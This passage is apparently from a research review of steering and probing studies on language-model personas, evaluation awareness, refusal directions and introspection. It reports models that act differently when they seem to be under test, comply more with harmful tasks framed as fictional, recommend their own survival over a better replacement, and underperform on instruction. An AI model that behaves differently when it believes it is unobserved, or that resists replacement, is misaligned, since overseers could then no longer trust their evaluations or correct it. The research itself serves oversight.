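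| Average score of harmful tasks minus benign ones | Default Assistant | Prompted to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Preference direction in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Comparison model that only encodes the text | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference reversed inside Gemma but not in the comparison model, so the wording of the conversation alone doesn't easily explain the reversal. Steering along the direction also changed the choices of six personas. Going from strongly negative to strongly positive steering raised their average chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5 to 95 percent. Personas can therefore differ in what they value as well as in how they talk. But a prompt created the evil persona here, and Lu and colleagues' role test did not measure whether steering away from the Assistant changes preferences.

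That test also did not measure consistency, because Lu and colleagues asked their five questions separately. A consistent speaker should keep the same name, past and opinions from one answer to the next. If the economist from São Paulo had given a Brazilian name and remembered the city later in a conversation, that would have been good evidence for a single character. But the model might instead have invented a new past each time.

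"Selection" may also be too strong a word for role-play. Danilov and colleagues found that prompted characters keep many of the Assistant's features. A feature for Gemma's identity as Google's language model was active in 11 to 68 percent of samples for the four prompted characters, but in at most 2 percent of stories. They conclude that a prompted character is the Assistant with additions, while a story character is not. The difference could partly reflect the format, since the Assistant and the prompted characters reply to a user and story characters don't. Still, the finding fits a mixture of speakers better than a clean replacement.

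Marks and colleagues don't claim the account is complete, and they leave open whether the model has goals of its own behind the characters or works more like an operating system that runs them. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all personas, which one might expect if a single agent lay behind them, and found no clear sign of any. In announcing the *persona selection model*, Anthropic was confident that it describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is exhaustive or will remain a good model. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical essay, argues that the account is already incomplete.

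Some behaviour fits the account very well. An unsteered Claude model in charge of a vending business promised one customer a delivery by hand and described itself as dressed in a blazer and tie. Other behaviour fits badly, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself over whether 3 + 5 is 8. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is trying to portray a coherent character and failing. That may be right, but very little could count against the account if every answer that no character would give is treated as a failed portrayal.

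## Treating a test as real use, or real use as a test

Developers test language models before release to predict how they will behave in deployment, when real people use them. For example, they check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The prediction can fail if the model acts differently when its context looks like a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested. An intervention that changed this recognition could make a model act during a test as it would in deployment, or treat an ordinary request as a test.

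Asking a model "is this a test?" is a poor way to measure evaluation awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, point out that the question suggests a test, so it may create the recognition it is meant to detect. Asking after the model has answered doesn't change that answer, but it shows only what the model can work out when prompted. Researchers can also count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, but this misses recognition the model doesn't put into words.

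These two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the older Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5.

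Describing the situation in the prompt does not reliably determine whether a model treats it as a test or as real use, either. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told several models that they were deployed, but the models still classified 15 to 55 percent of interactions as tests. Text written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points.

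### Directions for test and deployment

Researchers therefore look for the distinction in a model's internal activity. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, used 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in the situation they describe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused the pairs and give an example, in which one prompt reads "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". If *a* is the residual stream at a prompt's last token, the direction is:

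*v* = average over the pairs of [*a*(deployment prompt) − *a*(test prompt)]

Dividing *v* by its length gives v̂, and the dot product *a* · v̂ scores any new prompt, with higher scores for more deployment-like activity. Used this way, the direction is a linear probe. It can also serve as a steering vector, since adding it moves the model's activity towards deployment and subtracting it moves that activity towards a test.

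In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied the working that reasoning models write before they answer. They used a second language model to pick out passages that mentioned the possibility of a test. They then averaged the reasoning model's internal activity over each passage and trained a classifier to separate these passages from ordinary working. The classifier was right 93 to 95 percent of the time on new passages. However, it learned from passages that already put recognition of a test into words, so it may partly detect the words themselves.

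Any probe may also pick up surface differences, because test questions tend to be more structured than real requests. Nguyen and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.3-70B using AUC, the chance that a random test prompt is scored as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, where guessing gives 0.5. Their chosen probe scored 0.82, a random direction 0.52, prompt length 0.58 and the number of special characters 0.60. *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a smaller study of Llama-3.1-8B, reports about 0.81 for a direction taken from prompts that control for format. Models therefore seem to represent something about test framing beyond length and layout. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that this internal distinction is stronger in larger models, across the 15 they tested.

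### Models trained to mark a test

It is hard to check whether steering makes an ordinary model act as it would in deployment, because nobody knows exactly how it would act there. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently in testing and in deployment in a way they chose, which was its use of type hints. These are notes in a Python program about the kind of value a variable holds, such as `n: int`, which marks *n* as a whole number. Python normally ignores them when it runs a program.

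Hua and colleagues trained the model in two steps. They first continued its pre-training on two sets of documents about the model itself. One set stated that it writes type hints during tests but not in deployment. The other stated that it recognises a particular cue, a connection to a fictional evaluation company, as always meaning a test. They then used expert iteration, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and trains on the ones that show the wanted behaviour, here writing type hints in test settings. The resulting model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment.

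Steering this model towards deployment made it behave during a test as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained the cue. The model had learned that the cue always means a test, so the steering vector overrode direct evidence in the prompt.

Hua and colleagues took the vector from the model before the extra training, which had not yet learned to link tests with type hints. A vector from the trained model might have included the new habit of writing type hints in tests, and steering against it could have removed the hints without affecting how the model treated the situation. But a vector that made code more casual in general would also remove the hints, so the result depends on ruling that out.

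A harmless marker such as type hints makes this kind of experiment easier. Software can count type hints, whereas a partial refusal often needs a judge. Researchers also don't have to create a model that does something dangerous when it seems unobserved, and they know what successful steering should look like. But a damaged model might leave out type hints too, so they still need to check that the code works. Steering towards a test is harder to confuse with damage, because it should add correct hints.

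Donnelly and colleagues built a marker model that works outside programming. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents describing fictional models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep the sign in its final answer but leave the sign and any talk of tests out of its reasoning. The table shows how often the sign appeared on five sets of prompts. The vector comes from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, recomputed for this model.

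| Prompts | Unsteered | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Told it is deployed | Vector towards test | Vector towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| Formatting instructions (IFEval) | 2.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
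| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

Telling the model that it was not being tested reduced the marker to under 1 percent on all 14 sets of prompts that Donnelly and colleagues used for steering, while the vector left it on nine in ten exam questions. However, the vector reduced the marker more than telling the model it was deployed did, on all 14 sets. This agrees with Hua and colleagues' finding that steering can work even when there are strong signs of a test. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the word "deployed" need not contradict those signs, because a model can be deployed and under test at the same time.

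The comparison also depends on the vector's strength, which Donnelly and colleagues limited to preserve the model's performance. The prompts had an advantage because they stated or denied the exact condition that the training documents had linked to the sign. The model could have followed that rule without any deeper change in how it treated the situation.

In real conversations, the model can make the opposite error and treat real use as a test. The marker appeared on 15 percent of these conversations without steering and on 38 percent with the vector towards a test. Some of these users may in fact have been testing the model.

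The sign mostly reflects a prompt's resemblance to an exam, so it does not cover every kind of evaluation awareness. It appeared mainly on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that the text looked like a test question (a correlation of 0.42). It was slightly less common where the original model had remarked that the user might intend to test it (−0.09).

### Opposite effects in ordinary models

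Models without such training have given less consistent results. Abdelnabi and Salem steered three open reasoning models by editing their weights. They chose the 800 feed-forward neurons whose input weights best matched the probe's direction for "test" and added or subtracted that direction. The edit lasts until someone reverses it, but it serves the same purpose as adding a vector during a run.

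They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. Each task had two versions, one naming a real institution and the other an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". A model counted as carrying out a task if it called the required document-writing tool with any content at all. The table gives the share of tasks carried out for real institutions, then for invented ones.

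| Model | Unmodified | Away from "test" | Towards "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% / 70% | 29% / 53% | 56% / 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% / 38% | 42% / 68% | 22% / 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% / 21% | 9% / 15% | 28% / 40% |

All three unmodified models complied more often when the institution was invented, which is consistent with treating a test as having no real consequences. Suppressing the test direction lowered compliance in QwQ and Distill-Qwen, as expected, but roughly doubled it in Qwen3. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that Qwen3's hidden recognition of a test had been holding back harmful actions.

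Steering may also have raised Qwen3's compliance by damaging the model, because compliance rose in both directions, though only slightly when steering towards "test". The edits away from "test" were also up to five times as strong as those towards it. A comparison with equally large edits in random directions would show whether Qwen3 simply refuses less when disturbed. Scoring by tool calls can also overstate compliance. An unmodified Qwen3 called a tool to write a fake celebrity endorsement but labelled the text as fictional, which would count as full compliance under the tool-call rule. On other harmful requests, where a language model judged the answers, steering produced no significant change in compliance.

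In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) steered models during a test of whether they favour their own survival. Each of the test's 1,000 scenarios compares a deployed AI system with a slightly better replacement. The model gives advice twice, once as the deployed system and once as the replacement. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends the system it is playing both times.

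| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Self-preservation rate | Outputs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 56.7% | 0.8% |
| Evaluation awareness suppressed | 56.2% | 0.7% |
| Evaluation awareness induced | 39.9% | 5.2% |

Suppressing test awareness had almost no effect, so there is no sign that awareness had been lowering the model's rate of self-preservation. If the model had not treated the scenarios as tests, there was little awareness to suppress. Inducing awareness lowered the rate by 16.8 points. Mentions of a test are too rare to account for this drop, even if each one occurred in a different scenario, so any effect of awareness must have occurred mostly in scenarios where the model did not mention a test.

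But a lower rate does not necessarily mean that the model behaved better because it thought it was being tested. Migliarini and colleagues also found that heavily compressing the weights of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, lowered its rate from 66 to 42 percent, a larger drop than the one from inducing awareness. They suggest that a model needs a certain precision to keep inventing reasons for its own survival. Steering might interfere with this in the same way. In a second steered model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the rate fell from 33 percent to 22 when awareness was suppressed and to 27 when it was induced. The unsteered rate had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs, so these changes may be noise.

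Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows why such studies need unrelated vectors as controls. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on a multiple-choice test, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. They then measured how much of the loss each intervention reversed. Telling the model that it was deployed recovered 83 percent of the loss, while steering with their probe recovered less than 5 percent. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25 percent, and most of the best ones concerned deception, tests or multiple-choice answers. But a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as a control, recovered 22 percent. Without that control, researchers could easily have credited the relevant features' effect to evaluation awareness.

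### "Testing my ability" and "testing my limits"

A model may treat a request as a test of what it can do or of whether it will refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, looked for both readings in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. They chose 55 harmful requests that often led the model to mention a test and collected 500 answers to each. A language model labelled each mention, and its labels agreed well with blind human grading. Zhuang and Aranguri also steered Qwen3-32B with Hua and colleagues' vector. The percentages in the table cover only answers that mention a test.

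| | Unsteered | Towards test | Away from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only a test of ability | 29% | 57% | 19% |
| Mentions only a test of limits | 44% | 19% | 38% |
| Mentions both | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Mentions neither specifically | 19% | 4% | 42% |
| Compliance when it mentions ability | 57% | 71% | 60% |
| Compliance when it mentions limits | 25% | 26% | 36% |

Without steering, the model complied 32 points more often when it took the request as a test of ability than when it took it as a test of limits. The gap grew to 46 points with steering towards a test and shrank to 24 with steering away from one. Steering towards a test also roughly doubled the share of readings that mentioned only ability and more than halved the share that mentioned only limits. A figure for total evaluation awareness would not show this change.

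The labels alone do not show that the reading causes the behaviour, because more alarming requests may prompt both talk of limits and refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore took answers that had not mentioned a test and replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a sentence expressing either the ability reading or the limits reading. They did this for 52 requests and let the model continue 50 times from each. In their main comparison, the refusal rate was 21.9 points lower after the ability sentence than after the limits sentence. Most other wordings shifted refusals in the same direction, as did a repeat with a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think.

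This is good evidence that the two readings affect behaviour differently, at least once the model has written them down. It may also explain the opposite effects that Abdelnabi and Salem found. Suppressing "test" could make one model more cautious by removing the thought that nothing real is at stake, and another less cautious by removing the thought that someone is checking whether it refuses. Nobody has yet tested this by recording both readings in all three of Abdelnabi and Salem's models.

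The written sentence is probably not the only cause, however. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off the model's working just before a sentence about a test, the model expressed the same reading again in 66 percent of continuations. The request and the earlier working must already make that reading more likely.

### Detecting, mentioning and steering

Heidari and colleagues compared internal detection of tests, spoken awareness of them and the effects of steering in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, the direction from the 16 pairs separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the models rarely mentioned a test. A judge rated 3,000 answers per model from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of a test), and at least 93.9 percent scored 0.

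The probe did not predict which answers would mention a test. The correlation between its scores and the judge's stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was below what random directions reached. The judge scored so few answers above 0 that any correlation would be hard to detect, so this is weak evidence that detecting a test and mentioning it are unrelated. But it does show that the probe's scores and a count of mentions can't be substituted for each other.

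Steering along the same direction nevertheless made models talk about tests. In the three models with clear results, the average rating rose by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points at the most effective settings. A fourth, Qwen3-32B, responded irregularly and sometimes returned nothing, which is loss of frame. Half the prompts used to build the vector describe an evaluation, so subtracting it to steer towards a test may partly promote the vocabulary of testing. A rise in mentions of tests is therefore weaker evidence of a changed frame than a change in an unrelated behaviour, such as the use of type hints.

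Donnelly and colleagues' marker labels individual answers in which the model says nothing about a test, which allows a stricter check. They tried to predict the marker from activity just before the model began its working. Hua and colleagues' direction had a median AUC of 0.49 across four sets of prompts, no better than guessing, although steering with it had raised the marker's frequency on harmful requests from 5 to 41 percent. The best of the other methods reached 0.72 but was close to chance on one of the four sets. Adding or subtracting a large amount of a direction can thus influence a behaviour even if the direction's ordinary variation poorly predicts when the behaviour occurs.

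### Suppressing awareness before release

Anthropic has used this kind of steering on its own models before release and reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests. In April 2026, it inhibited Claude Mythos Preview's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, the steered model cooperated more with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. The steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

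More cooperation with misuse after steering could mean that recognising a test had made the model more careful, or that the steering weakened refusals in general. The choice of control matters a great deal because Zhuang and Aranguri cite a replication in a large open model in which unrelated vectors matched the effect of those designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

Later system cards describe evaluation awareness as common but its effects as limited. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. For Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)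 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Counting how often a model mentions being tested could therefore become less informative.

Methods that work on Claude may not work on other models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* applies four steering strategies from Claude's system cards to Kimi-K2.5, an open model. Only the strategy that contrasts fiction with reality transferred, and it changed harmful behaviour as well as the model's awareness of being tested. A new vector could raise or lower this awareness, but harmful behaviour fell at every strength in both directions. If awareness alone controlled harmful behaviour, raising and lowering it should have had opposite effects.

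## Reading a request differently or only answering differently

An intervention can change how a model reads its context, and therefore its answer, or it can change only the answer. Suppose a steered model refuses to explain how to bake a cake. Steering may have made it treat the request as dangerous, which would be a frame shift, or may only have made it more likely to output "Sorry, I cannot" whatever the request is.

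The three conditions for a frame shift concern only outputs, so they can't separate a model that reads a request differently from one that only answers it differently. Ye and colleagues' addition model met all three, but giving it more sums could not show whether it had changed task or only skipped a step. An experimenter needs to ask a different question, one that the model would answer differently under each explanation.

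### Two directions that both cause refusals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) devised the cleanest test of this kind in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared the internal activity of chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds markers after the request. At both positions, the model has received the complete request.

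Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests without any intervention. At the last token of such a request, the activity resembled that for harmless requests the model had answered. At the last token of the prompt, it resembled that for harmful requests the model had refused. The model may therefore register that a request is harmless and then prepare to refuse it anyway. But Zhao and colleagues raise a counterargument, which is that by the later position the model may have misjudged the request as harmful. Similarity between activations can't rule this out, so they turned to steering. They computed one direction at each position:

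harmfulness direction = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests, at the end of the request

refusal direction = average over refused requests − average over accepted requests, at the end of the prompt

In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet steering along either one made all three models refuse harmless requests. An experimenter who counted only refusals would conclude that the directions do the same thing.

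Zhao and colleagues then added a second question. The prompt now stated that the user wanted to make a cake and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the user prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The table shows the general pattern for harmless requests.

| Steering | Response to the request | Answer to the second question |
|---|---|---|
| None | helps | "No" |
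| Along the harmfulness direction | refuses | "Certainly" |
| Along the refusal direction | refuses | "No" |

To call the cake request harmful, the model has to output "Certainly", which usually introduces a helpful reply. If the harmfulness direction only promoted words of refusal, it would have pushed the model towards "No", and if it only promoted agreement, the model would not have refused the original request. A changed judgement of the request explains both results, but the direction might instead reverse whatever answer the model was about to give. Asking the steered model whether Paris is in Germany would test this.

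The result for the refusal direction is less conclusive. "No" is the right answer if the model still judges the cake harmless, but it is also a refusal word, and this direction makes such words more likely. If steering also changed the judgement, the push towards "No" could have hidden that change. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B", with their meanings swapped on half the trials, would remove the overlap.

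### Designing a second question

The same method works for other frames. The experimenter writes down both explanations, finds a question for which they predict different answers, and checks that the intervention doesn't favour one of those answers for some unrelated reason.

Suppose a user gives a model a twelve-sentence French report and asks for a two-sentence summary in English. After an intervention, the model writes all twelve sentences in English. It may now be treating the task as translation, or it may still be treating it as summarization but the intervention has made it unable to leave anything out.

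Researchers can test how a model reads a request by showing it two finished texts, a short summary and a full translation, and asking which one the user requested. The model then has to output only a letter. Asking it how long its answer should be is a worse test, because an intervention that makes long answers more likely might also make the word "twelve" more likely.

| Question, asked under the same intervention | If the model reads the request as translation | If it reads a summary request but can't shorten |
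|---|---|---|
| Which of these two texts did the user ask for? | the translation | the summary |
| Would leaving out a minor detail be a mistake? | yes | no |
| Which is the better subject line for an email, four words or forty? | four words | four words |

The last question is a control. If the model chooses the forty-word subject line, the intervention probably makes it prefer long texts in general. In that case, its answer to the first question is not evidence of how it reads the request.

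A model that has already written the translation can infer from its own text that it was translating, so the experimenter should ask before it writes anything. The intervention may also distort how the model reads the second question. Steering only at the tokens of the request would reduce this risk, because the steering could then affect the answer only through what the model carried forward from the request.

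### Recognising a test and acting on it

A direction that contrasts tests with deployment can combine recognising the situation with choosing what to do in it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates the two in a model fine-tuned to behave differently when it recognises a test. It uses *context probes*, directions for recognising the situation, and *behavior probes*, directions for selecting the action. Steering with a context probe made the model act more as it does in tests, without a proportional rise in how often it mentioned a test. This is the expected result if steering changed how the model read its situation and the trained action followed from that reading.

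The models trained to mark tests with the sign § provide further evidence. Donnelly and colleagues computed their steering vector from the original model, in which § had no connection with tests. The vector therefore probably affected the use of § by changing whether the models recognized a test, which training had linked to the sign.

Hua and colleagues' type-hint model has a second marker, but it doesn't rule out a mere change of style. According to Kroiz, Kocher and Hua's *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, the model's training documents also described it as using emojis with real users but not with evaluators. Steering towards deployment should then remove type hints and add emojis. A more casual style would also do both. An arbitrary marker is better because no ordinary change of style would produce it.

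When a model's output states that a situation is a test, that statement can also affect the model's later behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* combined steering with ablation, and its results indicated that verbalizing the recognition reinforces the change in behaviour. This is plausibly because a model's output becomes part of its context, so a sentence such as "this looks like a test" can influence everything generated after it. If so, a mention of a test is both a sign of recognition and a partial cause of the behaviour.

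However, the model's behaviour can change even when it doesn't say it is being tested. Kroiz and colleagues gave a partly trained version of Hua and colleagues' model coding questions with its written reasoning switched off. The model still used more type hints when the prompt suggested a test, and steering still moved their frequency in the expected direction. Kroiz and colleagues had to discard 17 percent of these answers because the model had reasoned anyway.

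In a further test, they told the model to decide whether it was in evaluation or deployment before answering. With reasoning off, this made almost no difference to type hints on average, but with reasoning on, it made a large difference. This fits the idea that writing the conclusion down strengthens its effect, though this time they had to discard 60 percent of the answers that were supposed to contain no reasoning.

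In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to use type hints more often in test-like contexts, then regenerated parts of the reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. Type hints remained 7.0 percentage points more common in tests than in deployment in a Nemotron model, and 65.3 points more common in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. The behaviour can therefore persist without detected mentions of a test, but how much of it persisted differed greatly between the two models.

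Studies of models without such training disagree. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on open models' answers. The content of the added sentences may explain some of the disagreement. If they mention only "a test", the measured effect could be an average of the different effects of the ability and limits readings.

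### Asking the model what happened

An experimenter could also ask the model whether something has changed and what. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) tested how well this works. The method, concept injection, is steering with a vector for a known concept. To get a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activity on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity on the same request with other words in place of "dust".

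The prompt told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A second language model judged the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes answers in which the model could have worked out the injection from its own text. In one such answer, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, noticed the odd word and then changed its answer.

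Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they were not just making it agree. When the prompt let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected injections in 18 percent of 50 trials, so it was not falsely claiming detection just because that was the easiest way to bring up the concept.

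These rates make a report much more informative than a denial. Suppose an experimenter intervenes in half of all runs, and the model reports an intervention in 20 percent of those runs and never in the others. A report then proves that the experimenter intervened, but a denial lowers the probability of an intervention only from 50 to about 44 percent.

A model can also deny detecting an injected concept while the concept visibly affects its answer. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer. With "vegetables" injected, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables "are good for me", which suits a speaker with a body. Lindsey describes such cases as a loss of the model's sense of identity. A model's account may therefore be least useful when steering is strong enough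 to change the speaker.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Follow-up studies in 2026 found similar abilities in open models but often separated detecting an injection from naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 38 percent of injections on average, but the rate was at least 90 percent for 55 concepts and zero for 63. When it detected an injection, it named the right concept 47 percent of the time for rarely detected concepts and 66 percent for the most easily detected ones. It did well on concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms and badly on irony, whereas Opus 4.1 had done best on abstract nouns such as "justice".

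*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither model gave a false alarm in control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But both often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, frequently "apples". The gap between detecting an injection and naming the concept was wider in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which studied models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61 percent of concept injections and 9 percent of injections of random directions, and it never reported one when nothing was injected. It named the right concept in only 3.3 percent of trials.

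*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions what the detection consists of. A model might represent its own state as a state ("a thought about dust"), or it might only respond to something irregular in its activity and report that. The second ability would be of little use for studying frame shifts, because it could show that something had changed but not whether the model now treats a request for a summary as a request for a translation.

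Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect injected vectors. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was fine-tuned to do this and then detected 95.5 percent of injections with no false alarms. But the fine-tuning may have taught the model to recognise injected vectors without making it better at describing its state in general.

A model's account can also match its changed state and still be wrong about how an output came about. Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" at the start of Opus 4.1's answer and, when asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activity preceding that word, the model said the word was intended. So the model's explanation depends on its earlier activity and isn't just invented afterward, but the experimenter had put that activity there. A model steered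 into translating might likewise say that it had meant to translate. That answer would be good evidence of the model's current reading of the request, but poor evidence of what caused it.

### Whether the question changes the speaker

Asking a model to examine itself may also change its persona. Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from the Assistant persona when users pressed them about their own nature. If a question about injected thoughts has this effect, the persona describing the internal state may not be the one whose answer the experimenter wanted to explain.

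Self-reports depend on the prompt and on the character that post-training produces, and either can make a model readier to report strange thoughts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B distinguished injections from controls with 75.2 percent accuracy under one prompt. Adding a document favourable to introspection cut this to 37.9 percent, largely because false alarms rose to 97 percent. Lindsey also tested versions of Claude that had the same pre-training but different post-training aimed at minimising refusals, and some of them often reported injections that had not happened.

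The results also changed when the prompt didn't mention injections. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent. But only two of the 50 answers contained any hint of the concept, so an experimenter could learn little from most of the extra "yes" answers about what the intervention had done.

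A persona created by the prompt can't by itself explain these results, because the prompt is the same in trials with and without an injection, yet the success rate is 20 percent with one and there are no false alarms without one. The injection might also change the persona, perhaps to one more inclined to report odd experiences. That persona would still have to name the right concept, although steering towards a concept makes its name more likely whatever the persona.

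*Did I See It or Think It?* addresses this last point by comparing how often a model names the injected concept when asked about its thoughts and under steering alone. Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked. In 34.7 percent of trials it detected and named the concept without claiming to see it in the image, and it gave false alarms in 0.3 percent of 972 trials. Qwen3-VL-8B named the concept less often when asked than under steering alone (8.7 percent). The evidence that a model can report the content of an injection is therefore good for Gemma and poor for Qwen.

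Questions about the request, such as whether making a cake could cause harm, avoid much of this problem because they don't prompt the model to describe itself. Researchers can also ask a different network, such as an activation oracle, which is a copy of a model trained to answer questions about activity inserted into it. Donnelly and colleagues inserted their marker model's activity into an oracle and asked whether the marker model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The oracle predicted the sign § with a median AUC of 0.63 across four sets of prompts, compared with 0.58 for the same network without oracle training, each at its own best setting.

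## Small changes that tip a model from one frame to another

Llama-3.1-8B switched languages when Gurgurov and colleagues set its English neurons to −1, but not when they set them to 0. In cases like this, the model may switch frames abruptly once the intervention passes a threshold. Alternatively, each increase in strength may shift the odds by the same amount, but steeply enough that the change only looks abrupt. Weak interventions show how close a model is to switching if the change is gradual, but they show almost nothing if there is a threshold.

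### Prior odds, examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues derived a formula for a slope. They treat two frames as rival hypotheses about the context, which the model weighs by Bayes' rule. Suppose that a chat model can answer either as its usual self or as a narcissist, and that its prompt contains N questions already answered as a narcissist would answer them. Let p be the probability that the model answers the next question that way too. The odds are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule gives them as a product:

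odds = prior odds × (probability of the examples from a narcissist ÷ their probability from the usual speaker)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds are the log prior odds plus a term for the evidence in the examples. If every example counted equally, this term would be proportional to N. But earlier studies found that language models' gains from further examples shrink as a power of N. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply N by a discount proportional to N^(−α), which makes the evidence term γ·N^(1−α).

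For steering, they assume that the log odds depend linearly on the residual stream h at the steered layer. In other words, the log odds equal w · h plus a constant, for some fixed vector w. Replacing h with h + m · v then adds m(w · v). Since w · v is the same for every prompt, a single number *a* can stand for it. The whole formula is:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

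The second line is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that converts log odds into a probability.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| m | steering strength, negative for steering away from the new frame | varies |
| N | number of examples in the prompt | varies |
| a | change in log odds for each unit of steering | 2 |
| b | log odds with no steering and no examples | −4 |
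| γ | evidence from the first example | 0.5 |
| α | how fast further examples lose value, from 0 (not at all) up to but not including 1 | 0.5 |

The two frames are equally likely when the log odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the new frame overtakes the old one:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values, N* is (8 − 4m)², which gives 64 examples without steering, 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 1.5. At strength 2, the frames are equally likely before the model has seen any examples. The table gives the probability of the new frame.

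| Examples | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

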